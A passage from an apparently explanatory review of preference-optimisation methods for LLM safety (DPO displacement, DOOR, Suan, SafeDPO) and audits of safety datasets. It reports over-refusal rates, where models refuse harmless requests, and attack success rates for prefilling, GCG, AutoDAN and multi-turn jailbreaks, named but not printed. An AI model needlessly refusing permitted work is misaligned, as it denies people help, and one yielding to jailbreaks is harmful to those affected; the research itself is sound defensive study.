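1. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, and set aside 15% for testing.
2. The model wrote two responses to each prompt.
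3. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as preferred.
4. When both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model picked the winner. Picking at random gave similar results.

They then ran DPO for one pass over the pairs, which took about a dozen updates. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. None of the pairs rewarded compliance over refusal, and nothing in the training aimed to make the models more helpful.

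The likely cause is that the models already refused so often before training. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and the two could be almost identical. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had refused twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training. The length-normalised CHES scores fit this explanation, because pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the two-refusal pairs and, separately, on only the two-non-refusal pairs. Refusal rates dropped both times, as they had with the full dataset.

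The training settings may partly explain the size of the drop. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell over the run, and a smaller one might have caused a smaller drop. They do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that DPO works well for general instruction-following, where displacement is probably often benign. The drop also occurred with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains towards a fixed gap between the log-ratios instead of an ever wider one.

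### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

Razin and colleagues compared three ways of preventing the drop. The first added a supervised term on the preferred response to the DPO loss. The second trained on "gold" pairs, each with a refusal and a non-refusal written by various other models and labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs.

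All three prevented the drop. Filtering raised the refusal rates more than the supervised term did, although Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's weight to maximise the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rates fell again above 15%.

The log-probabilities of the preferred responses follow a different pattern:

| Training | Change for Gemma-2B-IT | Change for Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
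|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Models trained on filtered pairs refused more often than those trained with the supervised term, even though the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability. That probability presumably went to refusals worded differently. Developers who monitor only the log-probability of the preferred responses would therefore wrongly rank the supervised term above filtering. The refusal rate in responses the model generates itself is the better measure.

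Developers may not need the score itself. Low-scoring pairs mostly have one refusal and one non-refusal, and developers can already find such mixed pairs in a dataset with safety labels. Razin and colleagues did not compare their filter with keeping all the mixed pairs. The good result with gold pairs suggests that keeping them all might be enough, although the gold runs also used a lower learning rate.

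### DOOR: separate terms for the two responses

Filtering leaves most of the data unused. Zhao and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), has a separate term for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_w \mid x \oplus y_{l,<k}\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, \ell_\theta(y_l)\big) \right]$$

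The first term is ordinary supervised training on the refusal $y_w$, except that the prompt is followed by the opening tokens of the harmful response, up to a randomly chosen length (written $x \oplus y_{l,<k}$). The model thus learns to refuse even when a harmful reply has already begun. Any fall in the refusal's probability increases this term, whereas in DPO a larger fall in the harmful response's probability can offset a fall in the refusal's.

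The second term is negative preference optimisation (NPO), an existing method for making a model unlearn unwanted text. It is essentially the DPO loss without the preferred response. It pushes down the probability of the harmful response with strength $2\sigma(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as that response becomes less probable. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the strength falls to about 0.15 by the time the log-ratio reaches −5. This decline protects the model in the same way as the shrinking weight in DPO.

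A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is $(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})^{1/\tau}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's probability at that point in the refusal under the reference policy, and $p^*$ is its probability under a model already trained for safety, for example with DPO. With $\tau$ at 5, a token that is 32 times as probable under the safety-trained model as under the reference gets twice the normal weight. Both versions also include supervised training on harmless instructions, to preserve the model's general abilities.

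Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of safe and harmful responses and measured how often several kinds of attack drew a harmful response. In the prefilling test, the reply already begins with harmful text. GCG and AutoDAN are automated attacks, and the multi-turn test spreads the attempt over a conversation. These are the success rates for Llama-3-8B, where lower is safer:

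| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Supervised training on refusals accounts for most of the improvement in the prefilling test. The NPO term seems to help more against GCG and AutoDAN, where DOOR cut attack success rates by about a third compared with supervised training alone. None of the methods gave much protection against multi-turn attacks on this model. On Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR lowered the multi-turn success rate from 55.4% to 34.7%, DPO lowered it to 44.6%, and plain DOOR only to 52.5%.

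DOOR did not make Llama-3-8B more cautious with harmless requests. The model's refusal rate on XSTest was 40.7% after DOOR training, compared with 40.9% for the original model, 44.0% after W-DOOR and 45.6% after DPO.

The experiment also shows displacement on pairs that Razin and colleagues would expect to be relatively unlikely to cause it, since each had one safe and one harmful response. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of the safe responses a lower average probability than the original model did. The attack success rate in the prefilling test still fell from 54.7% to 21.0%, so displacement may have limited the benefit of DPO but did not eliminate it.

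### Suan: holding both responses near the reference

DOOR adds a separate push towards the safe response. In Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, the remedy is a restraint on both responses. Their method, Suan, has a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau \right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left( \frac{\ell_\theta(y)}{2} \right)$$

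The first part resembles DPO's loss but leaves out the reference policy. In DPO, a pair's weight depends on how much the preferred response's lead has grown since training began, so every pair starts at 0.5, even if the model already strongly favours the safer response. In Suan, the weight depends on how far ahead the preferred response is now. With $\tau$ at 1, a pair whose two responses are equally probable has a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose preferred response is 150 times as probable as the other has a weight of about 0.002. Pairs that the model already gets right therefore have little effect on training.

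The second part keeps each response's probability close to its value under the reference policy. $\log\cosh$ is zero when the log-ratio is zero and rises in both directions, so a fall in the preferred response's probability below its reference value adds to the loss even if the gap is widening. For large log-ratios, the penalty rises almost linearly. Its gradient with respect to each log-ratio never exceeds $\beta/2$ in magnitude, so it cannot overwhelm the preference term, whereas a squared penalty could.

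These two parts give the loss a finite minimum, which DPO lacks when the labels never conflict. With the recommended settings of $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the pull towards the reference is at most 0.05. If training could adjust the two log-probabilities independently, the forces could balance only once the preferred response was at least seven times as probable as the other. Beyond some point, widening the gap would increase the loss.

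Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca's instructions, then trained it for one epoch on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They plot the change in the preferred responses' probability only for Gemma-2. In that model, the preferred responses lost much of their probability under DPO, and Suan largely prevented the loss.

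The next table averages their results over the eight models. The first four rows give the share of malicious prompts that drew an unsafe response. The two over-refusal rows give the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. Helpfulness is a judge model's score from 1 to 5.

| Test | Supervised only | DPO | IPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Instruct | 45.7% | 9.7% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
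| HarmBench | 39.6% | 4.8% | 26.3% | 11.6% |
| AdvBench | 42.6% | 5.6% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 39.3% | 4.1% | 29.9% | 10.1% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 4.2% | 25.3% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 1.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Cherednichenko and Klypa describe this as superior safety alignment, but DPO was safer on malicious prompts in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test, and Suan gave unsafe responses about twice as often on average. Suan did write more helpful answers and refuse far fewer harmless requests, with a lower over-refusal rate than DPO for every model on both tests. It is clearly better than IPO, since it matches IPO on over-refusal and is much safer. Whether it is better than DPO depends on how one weighs a harmful answer against a needless refusal.

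The comparison also favours Suan somewhat. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using Malicious Instruct, XSTest and AlpacaEval, three of the tests in the table, but ran the other methods with the default settings from their original papers. They did vary $\beta$ for DPO on Llama-3.1. At 0.01 the model's text quality collapsed, and other values did not reliably control how far the model moved from the reference model, whereas a larger $\beta$ in Suan consistently kept the two closer.

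Displacement accompanied opposite problems in the two sets of experiments. Razin and colleagues' models began to comply with harmful requests, while Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO models refused too many harmless ones. The training pairs may explain the difference. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals, so training lowered the probability of a refusal in nearly every pair, and refusing in general became less likely. PKU-SafeRLHF has many pairs in which only the unsafe response complies with the request, so training on it makes compliance less likely instead. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute the excessive refusals to DPO's drift from the reference policy, but they did not test this separately. Suan's weaker push on pairs that are already correct could account for part of the improvement.

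## Where safety pairs come from and what their labels mean

Training pairs partly determine whether DPO leaves a model refusing too little or too much. Many researchers take their pairs from public datasets, and two of the most common are PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Both datasets mark a preferred response in every pair, but the preference means something different in each.

### Rankings and safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF

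Ji and colleagues built PKU-SafeRLHF from 44,600 prompts, most of which invite a harmful answer. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, working from human examples. The responses came from Alpaca-7B and two similar models fine-tuned from later versions of Llama. The dataset has 265,000 question–answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same question.

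Ji and colleagues made the two answers differ by generating one response, then ten more, and keeping the three whose sentence embeddings were least similar to the first. They removed garbled text and randomly picked one of the remaining responses to pair with the first. This probably reduces the number of near-identical pairs, which Razin and colleagues linked to likelihood displacement. However, Razin and colleagues measured similarity using the trained model's hidden embeddings, and two responses with different sentence embeddings can still be similar by that measure.

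Annotators followed the same rule for safety labels as in BeaverTails, the group's earlier dataset, but with 19 categories of harm instead of 14. The categories include violence, drugs and cybercrime, but also copyright, insults and environmental damage. Unsafe responses also have one of three severity levels:

| Severity | Typical harm | What it takes to deal with it | Example for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
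| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures | Revealing a friend's contact details by accident |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death | Government or professional help | Disclosing someone's health or financial records |
| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources | Leaking millions of people's records |

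These levels are broad. "Moderate", for example, can cover both a response that could get one person killed and one that could expose someone's bank details.

As in BeaverTails, annotators ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues also collected a single overall ranking. Models trained on this ranking beat the models they started from in 86–89% of comparisons for harmlessness and 81–84% for helpfulness. Models trained on the separate rankings did so in 87–94% for harmlessness and 87–88% for helpfulness. The higher win rates with separate rankings may not come entirely from the labels, because those runs also used a different algorithm, Safe RLHF, which trains a cost model alongside the reward model.

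### One preference per pair in HH-RLHF

Anthropic released HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") in 2022. Each pair has only one label, which marks the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the less harmful response in another. Neither response has a safety label, so developers cannot tell from the labels whether a pair is mixed, both-safe or both-unsafe.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give an example in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The preferred reply begins with "Sure" and asks what the question is, and the dispreferred reply declines to give the address. Using this pair as safety data would train the model to comply with a request it should refuse.

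### What an audit of both datasets found

Kumar and colleagues needed pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one for a training method that presents easy examples before hard ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. It classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the dispreferred responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%, met the criterion and were kept.

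They conclude that the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are "effectively inverted", but their own figures point to a different problem. Combining the shares they report gives this breakdown of the judge's verdicts:

| Judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response safe, other unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
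| Preferred response unsafe, other safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Very few PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are inverted. When the judge found one response safe and the other unsafe, the annotators had labelled the safe one as safer about 98% of the time. The safer-than labels therefore seem accurate for these mixed pairs, but it is a mistake to read them as labels of whether a response is safe.

In HH-RLHF, both responses are safe in most pairs, probably because many of the requests are harmless. A clumsy answer to a cooking question can be the worse of two responses without being dangerous, so a safe dispreferred response is not a labelling error. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe response are more worrying, because annotators preferred the unsafe response in almost one in five of them, and DPO on those pairs would train the model to favour harmful responses.

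### How much depends on the judge

The 82.2% figure could reflect an overly strict judge, although the judge's written policy is narrower than the dataset's. The judge's policy covers dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, while the dataset's 19 categories also include copyright and environmental damage. If the judge and the annotators applied their policies equally strictly, the judge should find fewer unsafe responses than the annotators did.

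Kumar and colleagues also compared the judge with human labels on 200 responses to safety test prompts, half of which the judge had rated unsafe. Two of the authors labelled the responses without seeing the judge's ratings. The judge agreed with their final labels 93.0% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had rated a response safe when they considered it unsafe. This suggests the judge is slightly lenient. However, the responses came from newer models than those used to generate PKU-SafeRLHF's responses, and the labels reflect the authors' view of safety, which may differ from that of the dataset's annotators.

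The dataset's own labels suggest that a much smaller share of responses is unsafe. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation tools on labelled responses. OpenAI's tool was right 53% of the time, flagged 5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe ones. If $u$ is the unsafe share of the test set, these figures require

$$0.53 = 0.05\,u + 0.998\,(1 - u), \qquad u \approx 0.49$$

The same calculation with the figures for Google's Perspective API gives about 0.50. By contrast, the audit's judge rated as unsafe about 90% of all the PKU-SafeRLHF responses it evaluated. If half of the responses in the dataset are unsafe, at most half of the preferred ones should be unsafe, because annotators normally rank a safe response above an unsafe one.

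This estimate is uncertain because Ji and colleagues may have balanced their test set deliberately, but it is close to the 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses that Dai and colleagues' annotators found harmful on similar prompts. Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they selected their 43,452 pairs, which may include a higher proportion of both-unsafe pairs than the full dataset. They also do not compare the judge's verdicts with the dataset's labels on the same responses, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judge. The audit is a good reason to check whether preferred responses are safe, but 82.2% is probably too high for the full dataset.

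Existing safety labels can also replace the judge as a filter. Kumar and colleagues used the labels in BeaverTails to pair every safe response to a prompt with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This produced 45,175 pairs from 4,617 prompts. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, two models gave the safe response the higher probability in 61% and 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 86% and 89% after DPO on the judge-filtered pairs.

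Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower figures to noise in BeaverTails. Consistency may be another reason, since one judge applied one policy to all the filtered pairs. A model can learn one judge's boundary more easily than the boundaries of many annotators, even if that judge is no more accurate.

### How often annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about safety, even with training and detailed guidelines. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels, then had crowdworkers make the final decision. GPT-4 checked a sample of each batch, followed by a quality control team and the researchers. Agreement between any two groups ranged from 82.3% (GPT-4 and the crowdworkers) to 88.2% (the project managers and the researchers). The crowdworkers had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so the two would probably have agreed less often if they had labelled independently.

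Agreement was only 66.53% when Dai and colleagues' annotators judged which of two responses was safer. A simple model shows what such a figure could mean. Suppose each annotator independently identifies the safer response with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 66.53% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.79, so roughly one label in five would be wrong. At 85% agreement, about one in twelve would be wrong. Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. They are probably most common when two responses are almost equally harmful, and then there may be no clearly correct label.

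The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but repeated judgements are needed to distinguish close comparisons from clear ones. Most datasets have only one label per pair. DPO therefore starts with the same weight on a pair that annotators would split evenly on and a pair that they would all judge the same way.

### Pairs from one model or several

Developers can also generate responses themselves and choose the preferred one automatically. A common shortcut is to take the preferred response from a stronger model and the dispreferred one from the model in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this works poorly for safety.

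Researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then ran DPO on pairs built in several ways from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They tested each model on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Safety of the trained model |
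|---|---|---|
| The model's own best-scoring response | The model's own worst-scoring response | Best |
| Best-scoring response from a pool of 6 or 11 models | Worst-scoring response from the same pool | Intermediate |
| Response from GPT-4o or a larger model, or the dataset's human-chosen one | The model's own response | Worst |

In a separate experiment with general prompts, the choice of method barely affected average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, so developers who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

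Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a model can distinguish responses by their source. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the preferred responses from the others. The model could lower the loss by favouring GPT-4o's style without learning anything about safety. When the model generated both responses itself, their styles were similar and the loss fell gradually.

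The shortcut can also label GPT-4o's response as preferred without checking that it is safer. If both models refuse, DPO lowers the probability of the trained model's own refusal relative to GPT-4o's, which could weaken refusals even if style had no effect. The missing check cannot explain the whole result, however, because a reward model chose the responses from the mixed pools, and those pairs still produced less safe models than self-generated pairs did.

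Self-generated pairs are not always better. They made Razin and colleagues' models less likely to refuse, probably because most of the pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, started from models with only supervised safety training, which probably produced more varied responses. Together, the results suggest that the two responses in a pair should differ clearly in safety but be similar in style.

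### Refusals written by the model itself

A model that rarely refuses may not produce a safe response to use in a pair. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of preferred responses while training Index-1.9B-Chat, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They either took refusals from a human-written collection or generated them by instructing the model, through its system prompt, to refuse the request. In both cases, the dispreferred response was the model's ordinary answer.

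Li and colleagues chose the second method because the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, though they give no figures for this comparison. Their explanation is that the model assigns these refusals a low probability, so learning to produce them requires a larger change. This is consistent with DPO, in which the upward push on each token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability.

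Their example suggests another possible cause. When the prompt asks how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal is an apology for being unable to answer "this question", which would fit almost any prompt, while the model's own refusal mentions computer viruses. Training that makes an all-purpose refusal more likely could easily make it more likely on harmless prompts too, whereas a specific refusal is tied more closely to the request.

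Refusals written by the model itself guard against over-refusal and unnecessary changes to the model, but the ordinary answer still needs checking because it may also be a refusal.

### Choosing the best and worst of several samples

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used sampling for a family of open Japanese models. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote four responses, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response the dispreferred one. For safety prompts, the scores ran from 1 to 5, and a pair had to pass three checks:

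- The preferred response had to score above 3.
- The scores had to differ by at least 1.
- The longer response could have at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

The score threshold guards against rewarding the least bad of four harmful responses, and the minimum difference removes ties. The length limit stops the model from learning to write longer or shorter answers instead of safer ones. DPO sums log-ratios over every token, so length can affect the gap between the two responses' totals.

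The length limit removes pairs of a short refusal and a long harmful answer, even when they differ very clearly in safety. The remaining pairs are more likely to contrast two full answers, or a detailed refusal with a brief harmful reply. The rules also allow a response that scores 5 to be paired with one that scores 4, although both would qualify as preferred responses.

Only 1,193 of the 154,561 training pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, or 0.8%, came from the safety prompts. The rest came mainly from prompts about general instructions, mathematics and coding, with preferences based on helpfulness.

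### A minimum gap and an absolute threshold

Arif and colleagues used similar filters to train their safety patches. Each response has a risk score $S$, with higher values meaning more risk, and a pair must satisfy two conditions:

$$|S(y_l) - S(y_w)| > \tau_{\text{margin}}, \qquad S(y_w) < \tau_{\text{winner}}$$

The first condition removes pairs whose responses are almost equally risky, where the label could easily be wrong. The second removes pairs whose preferred response is itself too risky, so that the model does not learn to favour one harmful response over another. For toxicity, Arif and colleagues set the minimum gap to 0.3 and the limit for the preferred response to 0.5. Some invented scores show how the conditions work together:

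| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Kept |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Removed because the gap is too small |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Removed because the preferred response is too toxic |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Kept, although both responses score below 0.5 |

The last row shows that the two conditions do not guarantee a mixed pair. Guaranteeing one would require a third condition, that the dispreferred response scores above the limit. The absolute value in the formula would also keep a pair in which the preferred response scores 0.45 and the dispreferred response 0.10, even though the label is reversed. A signed difference, $S(y_l) - S(y_w)$, would remove such a pair.

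For harmful requests, Arif and colleagues used a stricter rule and kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated the preferred response safe and the other unsafe. Each pair therefore has one safe and one unsafe response, as long as the classifier is correct.

They then used the same classifier to measure how often the trained model gave unsafe responses, just as Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both filtering and testing. If a classifier consistently misses a type of harm, the filter can keep examples of that harm as preferred responses, and the test will miss it when the model reproduces it. A second judge, or human ratings of a sample, would help reveal such errors.

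## Ruling out unsafe responses with safety labels

Filtering out a pair in which annotators preferred a harmful response stops the model from learning that preference, but it also discards the evidence that the response was harmful. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research presented at ICLR in 2026, reverses many of these pairs instead. It uses helpfulness preferences and safety labels, and needs no rankings of which response is safer. Kim and colleagues derived it from the requirement that a model never produce an unsafe response.

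### A constraint with no exceptions

The starting point is the penalised objective of RLHF with a constraint on the cost $c(x, y)$, where a cost above zero means that a response is unsafe:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } y \text{ that } \pi_\theta \text{ can produce}$$

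The model must give every unsafe response a probability of zero. Most earlier methods instead limit the average harmfulness of responses, so they allow a few harmful ones if the rest are harmless enough.

Kim and colleagues move the constraint into the reward. A safe response keeps its helpfulness reward, and an unsafe one gets a reward of minus infinity:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

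The best policy has the same form as in DPO, with $r_c$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The second line is zero because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, so this policy never gives an unsafe response, and the sum $Z(x)$ covers only the safe ones. The constraint doesn't change the odds between any two safe responses. The next table shows this for the request to read a sister's diary, with invented rewards and $\beta = 0.1$.

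| Response | Helpfulness reward | Reference policy | Best policy without the constraint | Best policy with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests talking to her (safe) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Declines in one sentence (safe) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Explains how to open the lock (unsafe) | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Says to take it while she is out (unsafe) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |

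Training for helpfulness without the constraint makes the model most likely to give the instructions for opening the lock. Adding the constraint makes it most likely to suggest talking, because that is the more helpful of the two safe responses.

The formula fails if the reference policy never gives a safe response, because $Z(x)$ is then zero. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that, for every prompt, safe responses have a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$. They consider this assumption mild because a refusal is always possible. It is mild for a language model, which gives every response at least a tiny probability.

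Their proof replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty $C$ for unsafe responses and lets $C$ grow. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the best policy gives unsafe responses a total probability of at most $\epsilon$ once

$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

The required penalty is small. Suppose rewards span a range of 5, the reference policy gives a safe response once in a million attempts, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A penalty of about 7.1 then keeps unsafe responses below one in a thousand. Most of that penalty offsets the range of rewards, and the rarity of safe responses adds only 1.4.

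### Keeping, swapping and discarding pairs

We can't observe $r_c$, but safety labels determine much of what it implies about a pair. If only one response is safe, its reward is finite and the other's is minus infinity, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the safe response always wins. If both are safe, $r_c$ equals $r$, so the helpfulness preference is still valid. If both are unsafe, the difference between their rewards is undefined.

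This leads to a simple rule for changing the dataset:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What happens to the pair | Preferred response in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Kept | The more helpful one |
| Safe | Unsafe | Kept | The safe one |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swapped | The safe one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discarded | None |

In the first version, from 2025, Kim and colleagues described the method as reordering preferences with the safety labels and then applying DPO. They prove that this gives the same expected loss as DPO on preferences that follow $r_c$. The proof relies on excluding pairs of two unsafe responses from the ideal data too, on the grounds that the best policy never produces either response.

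The rule makes the boundary between safe and unsafe much more important than it is in ordinary DPO. PKU-SafeRLHF counts both a minor insult and a plan for mass violence as unsafe, so both get a reward of minus infinity, and any safe response, however unhelpful, beats either one. The theory also does not allow for labelling errors, so it treats a preference based on a mistaken safety label as certain.

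### The safety margin

Kim and colleagues were concerned that swapping alone might suppress unsafe responses too slowly. They therefore added a safety margin $\Delta$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta g - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, as in DPO, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the safety labels (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) after any swap. The margin is subtracted only for mixed pairs, because $h_l - h_w$ is 1 for them and 0 for both-safe pairs.

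The margin does not change the direction of an update, only its weight. For a mixed pair, the weight is $\sigma(\Delta - \beta g)$, which can never exceed 1. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 0.1. The weight then stays above one half until $\beta g$ reaches 10, which means a gap of 100:

| Gap $g$ | Weight without a margin | Weight with Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
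| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.000006 | 0.12 |

At the start of training, a mixed pair has twice the weight of a both-safe pair. The ratio then grows, because the weight on both-safe pairs shrinks as the model learns them, while the weight on mixed pairs hardly changes.

A gap of 100 means the odds of the safe response against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of about $10^{43}$. Much of this growth has to come from making the unsafe response less likely. For example, a safe response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a log-probability of about −45, which can rise to 0 at most, so the log-probability of the unsafe response must fall by at least 55. The loss does not prevent the safe response from losing probability as well, because the margin applies to the same difference that DPO uses.

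### What the guarantee covers

Kim and colleagues also prove that the margin does not change which policies are optimal. With or without it, an optimal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so requiring a larger lead over them has no further effect.

This result describes a limit that training cannot reach. On a mixed pair, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{\Delta - \beta g})$, which falls towards zero as the gap $g$ widens but would reach it only at an infinite gap. With $\Delta$ at 10 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is about 10 at the start, 0.69 at a gap of 100 and 0.01 at a gap of 146.

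Kim and colleagues trained for three epochs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With eight pairs on each of 16 GPUs, that is at most about 630 updates. The margin affects how far the model gets in those updates, so models trained with different margins can differ even though their losses have the same theoretical optimum. Cherednichenko and Klypa point out that preference training generally rarely converges, so the form of the gradient matters more than the optimum.

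The guarantee also depends on which responses the data contain. The proof applies to an average over all the pairs that the reference policy could produce, but a real dataset has only one or a few pairs per prompt. As Xu and colleagues showed for DPO, the loss can then approach its minimum while the model gives most of the probability to a response missing from the data, and that response may be harmful. Neither the swap nor the margin prevents this. The model has to generalise from the harmful responses in its data to similar ones, and only experiments can test whether it does.

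Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same rule and margin with other preference losses, such as IPO, and keep the same guarantees. This appears to be wrong for IPO. In one common form, its loss is $(\beta g - 1)^2$, so adding the margin for a mixed pair gives $(\beta g - \Delta - 1)^2$. This is lowest when $\beta g = \Delta + 1$. Because that gap is finite, the unsafe response would keep some probability, and changing the margin would change the optimum. A finite target might still be useful, because training would stop pushing the two responses apart once it reached the target, but Kim and colleagues left such versions for future work.

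### How much the swap and the margin contribute

For the main experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs, and used the result as the reference policy. They compared SafeDPO with ordinary DPO trained on helpfulness preferences, on harmlessness preferences, and on helpfulness preferences without the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe. They also added the margin to each of these variants. Each model generated one response per test prompt. A response counted as harmless if a cost model trained on similar data gave it a cost of zero or less, and a reward model scored helpfulness.

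| Training | Harmless ratio, no margin | Harmless ratio, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, no margin | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 38.6% | 51.6% | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe winners removed | 50.5% | 62.1% | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 76.8% | 93.9% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.2% | – | 4.9 |

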